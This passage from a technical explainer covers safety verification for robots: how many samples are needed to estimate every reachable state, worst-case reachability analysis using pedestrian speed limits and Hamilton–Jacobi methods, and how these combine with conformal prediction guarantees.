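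(sR/r)^d × ln(1/(2η)) / 2^(d+1)

independent samples, every estimation method fails on at least one such system with a probability above η.

With s = 2, η = 0.05 and an accuracy of a tenth of R, this comes to about 115 samples in two dimensions, 11,500 in four and 115 million in eight. Doubling the time horizon squares s, which multiplies the eight-dimensional figure by 256. Up to logarithmic and constant factors, the same number of samples is also enough for every reachable state to lie within r of the estimate. The lower bound is for the hardest system in the class, so a particular robot may need far fewer samples.

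Nineteen recordings are enough for the conformal guarantee in any number of dimensions, because the guarantee covers only the next run from the same distribution. The number needed grows exponentially with dimension when the claim extends to every state the system could reach.

Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which uses the endpoints found so far to choose more informative starting states. The table gives the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the error, calculated from their fitted error curves.

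| Dimensions | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

They conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. The fitted curves suggest a somewhat larger benefit, since the error also fell faster with each additional sample. But the factor still roughly triples between four and eight dimensions, and the lower bound doesn't cover adaptive sampling, so the experiment is the only evidence of how adaptive sampling scales.

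### Worst-case verification

An engineer can also make a claim about every reachable state by computing the set of these states from a model. The engineer writes down how the system moves and sets limits on everything uncertain, such as wind, sensor error or the speed of a pedestrian. The computation then encloses every trajectory that the model and the limits allow. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, none of these trajectories is unsafe, however improbable. The proof doesn't need recorded episodes, exchangeability or a δ.

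Suppose nobody in the square moves faster than 2 metres per second. One second from now, a pedestrian will be within 2 metres of where she stands now, so a robot that stays 2.5 metres from that point will be at least half a metre from her. Four seconds ahead, the disc she could be in has a radius of 8 metres, and the discs around a few pedestrians block the whole square. The robot must also allow for an unseen pedestrian behind every van. If a cyclist rides through at 5 metres per second, the assumption fails and the proof no longer guarantees anything, not even a bound on the probability of a collision.

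Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a classical method, computes for each state whether the system can still avoid failure. Its standard form stores a value for every point on a grid, which becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. The highway simulation in which Tabbara and colleagues tested their safety filters has ten, so a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10^20 values. They therefore trained a neural network to approximate the values, and then needed a statistical certificate.

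One planner can use both approaches. If the speed limit holds, the pedestrian is always inside the worst-case disc, so the robot needs to avoid only the overlap of that disc with the conformal one, and coverage stays at 1−δ. At one step (0.1 seconds) ahead, the worst-case disc has a radius of 0.2 metres and may be smaller than the conformal one. Several seconds ahead, the forecast is usually more informative.

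A motor's maximum speed may follow from its physics, but engineers often estimate limits on wind or sensor error from measurements. If they take the largest disturbance in n recorded runs as the limit, a new run exceeds it with probability 1/(n+1), so the claim about every trajectory becomes probabilistic again.
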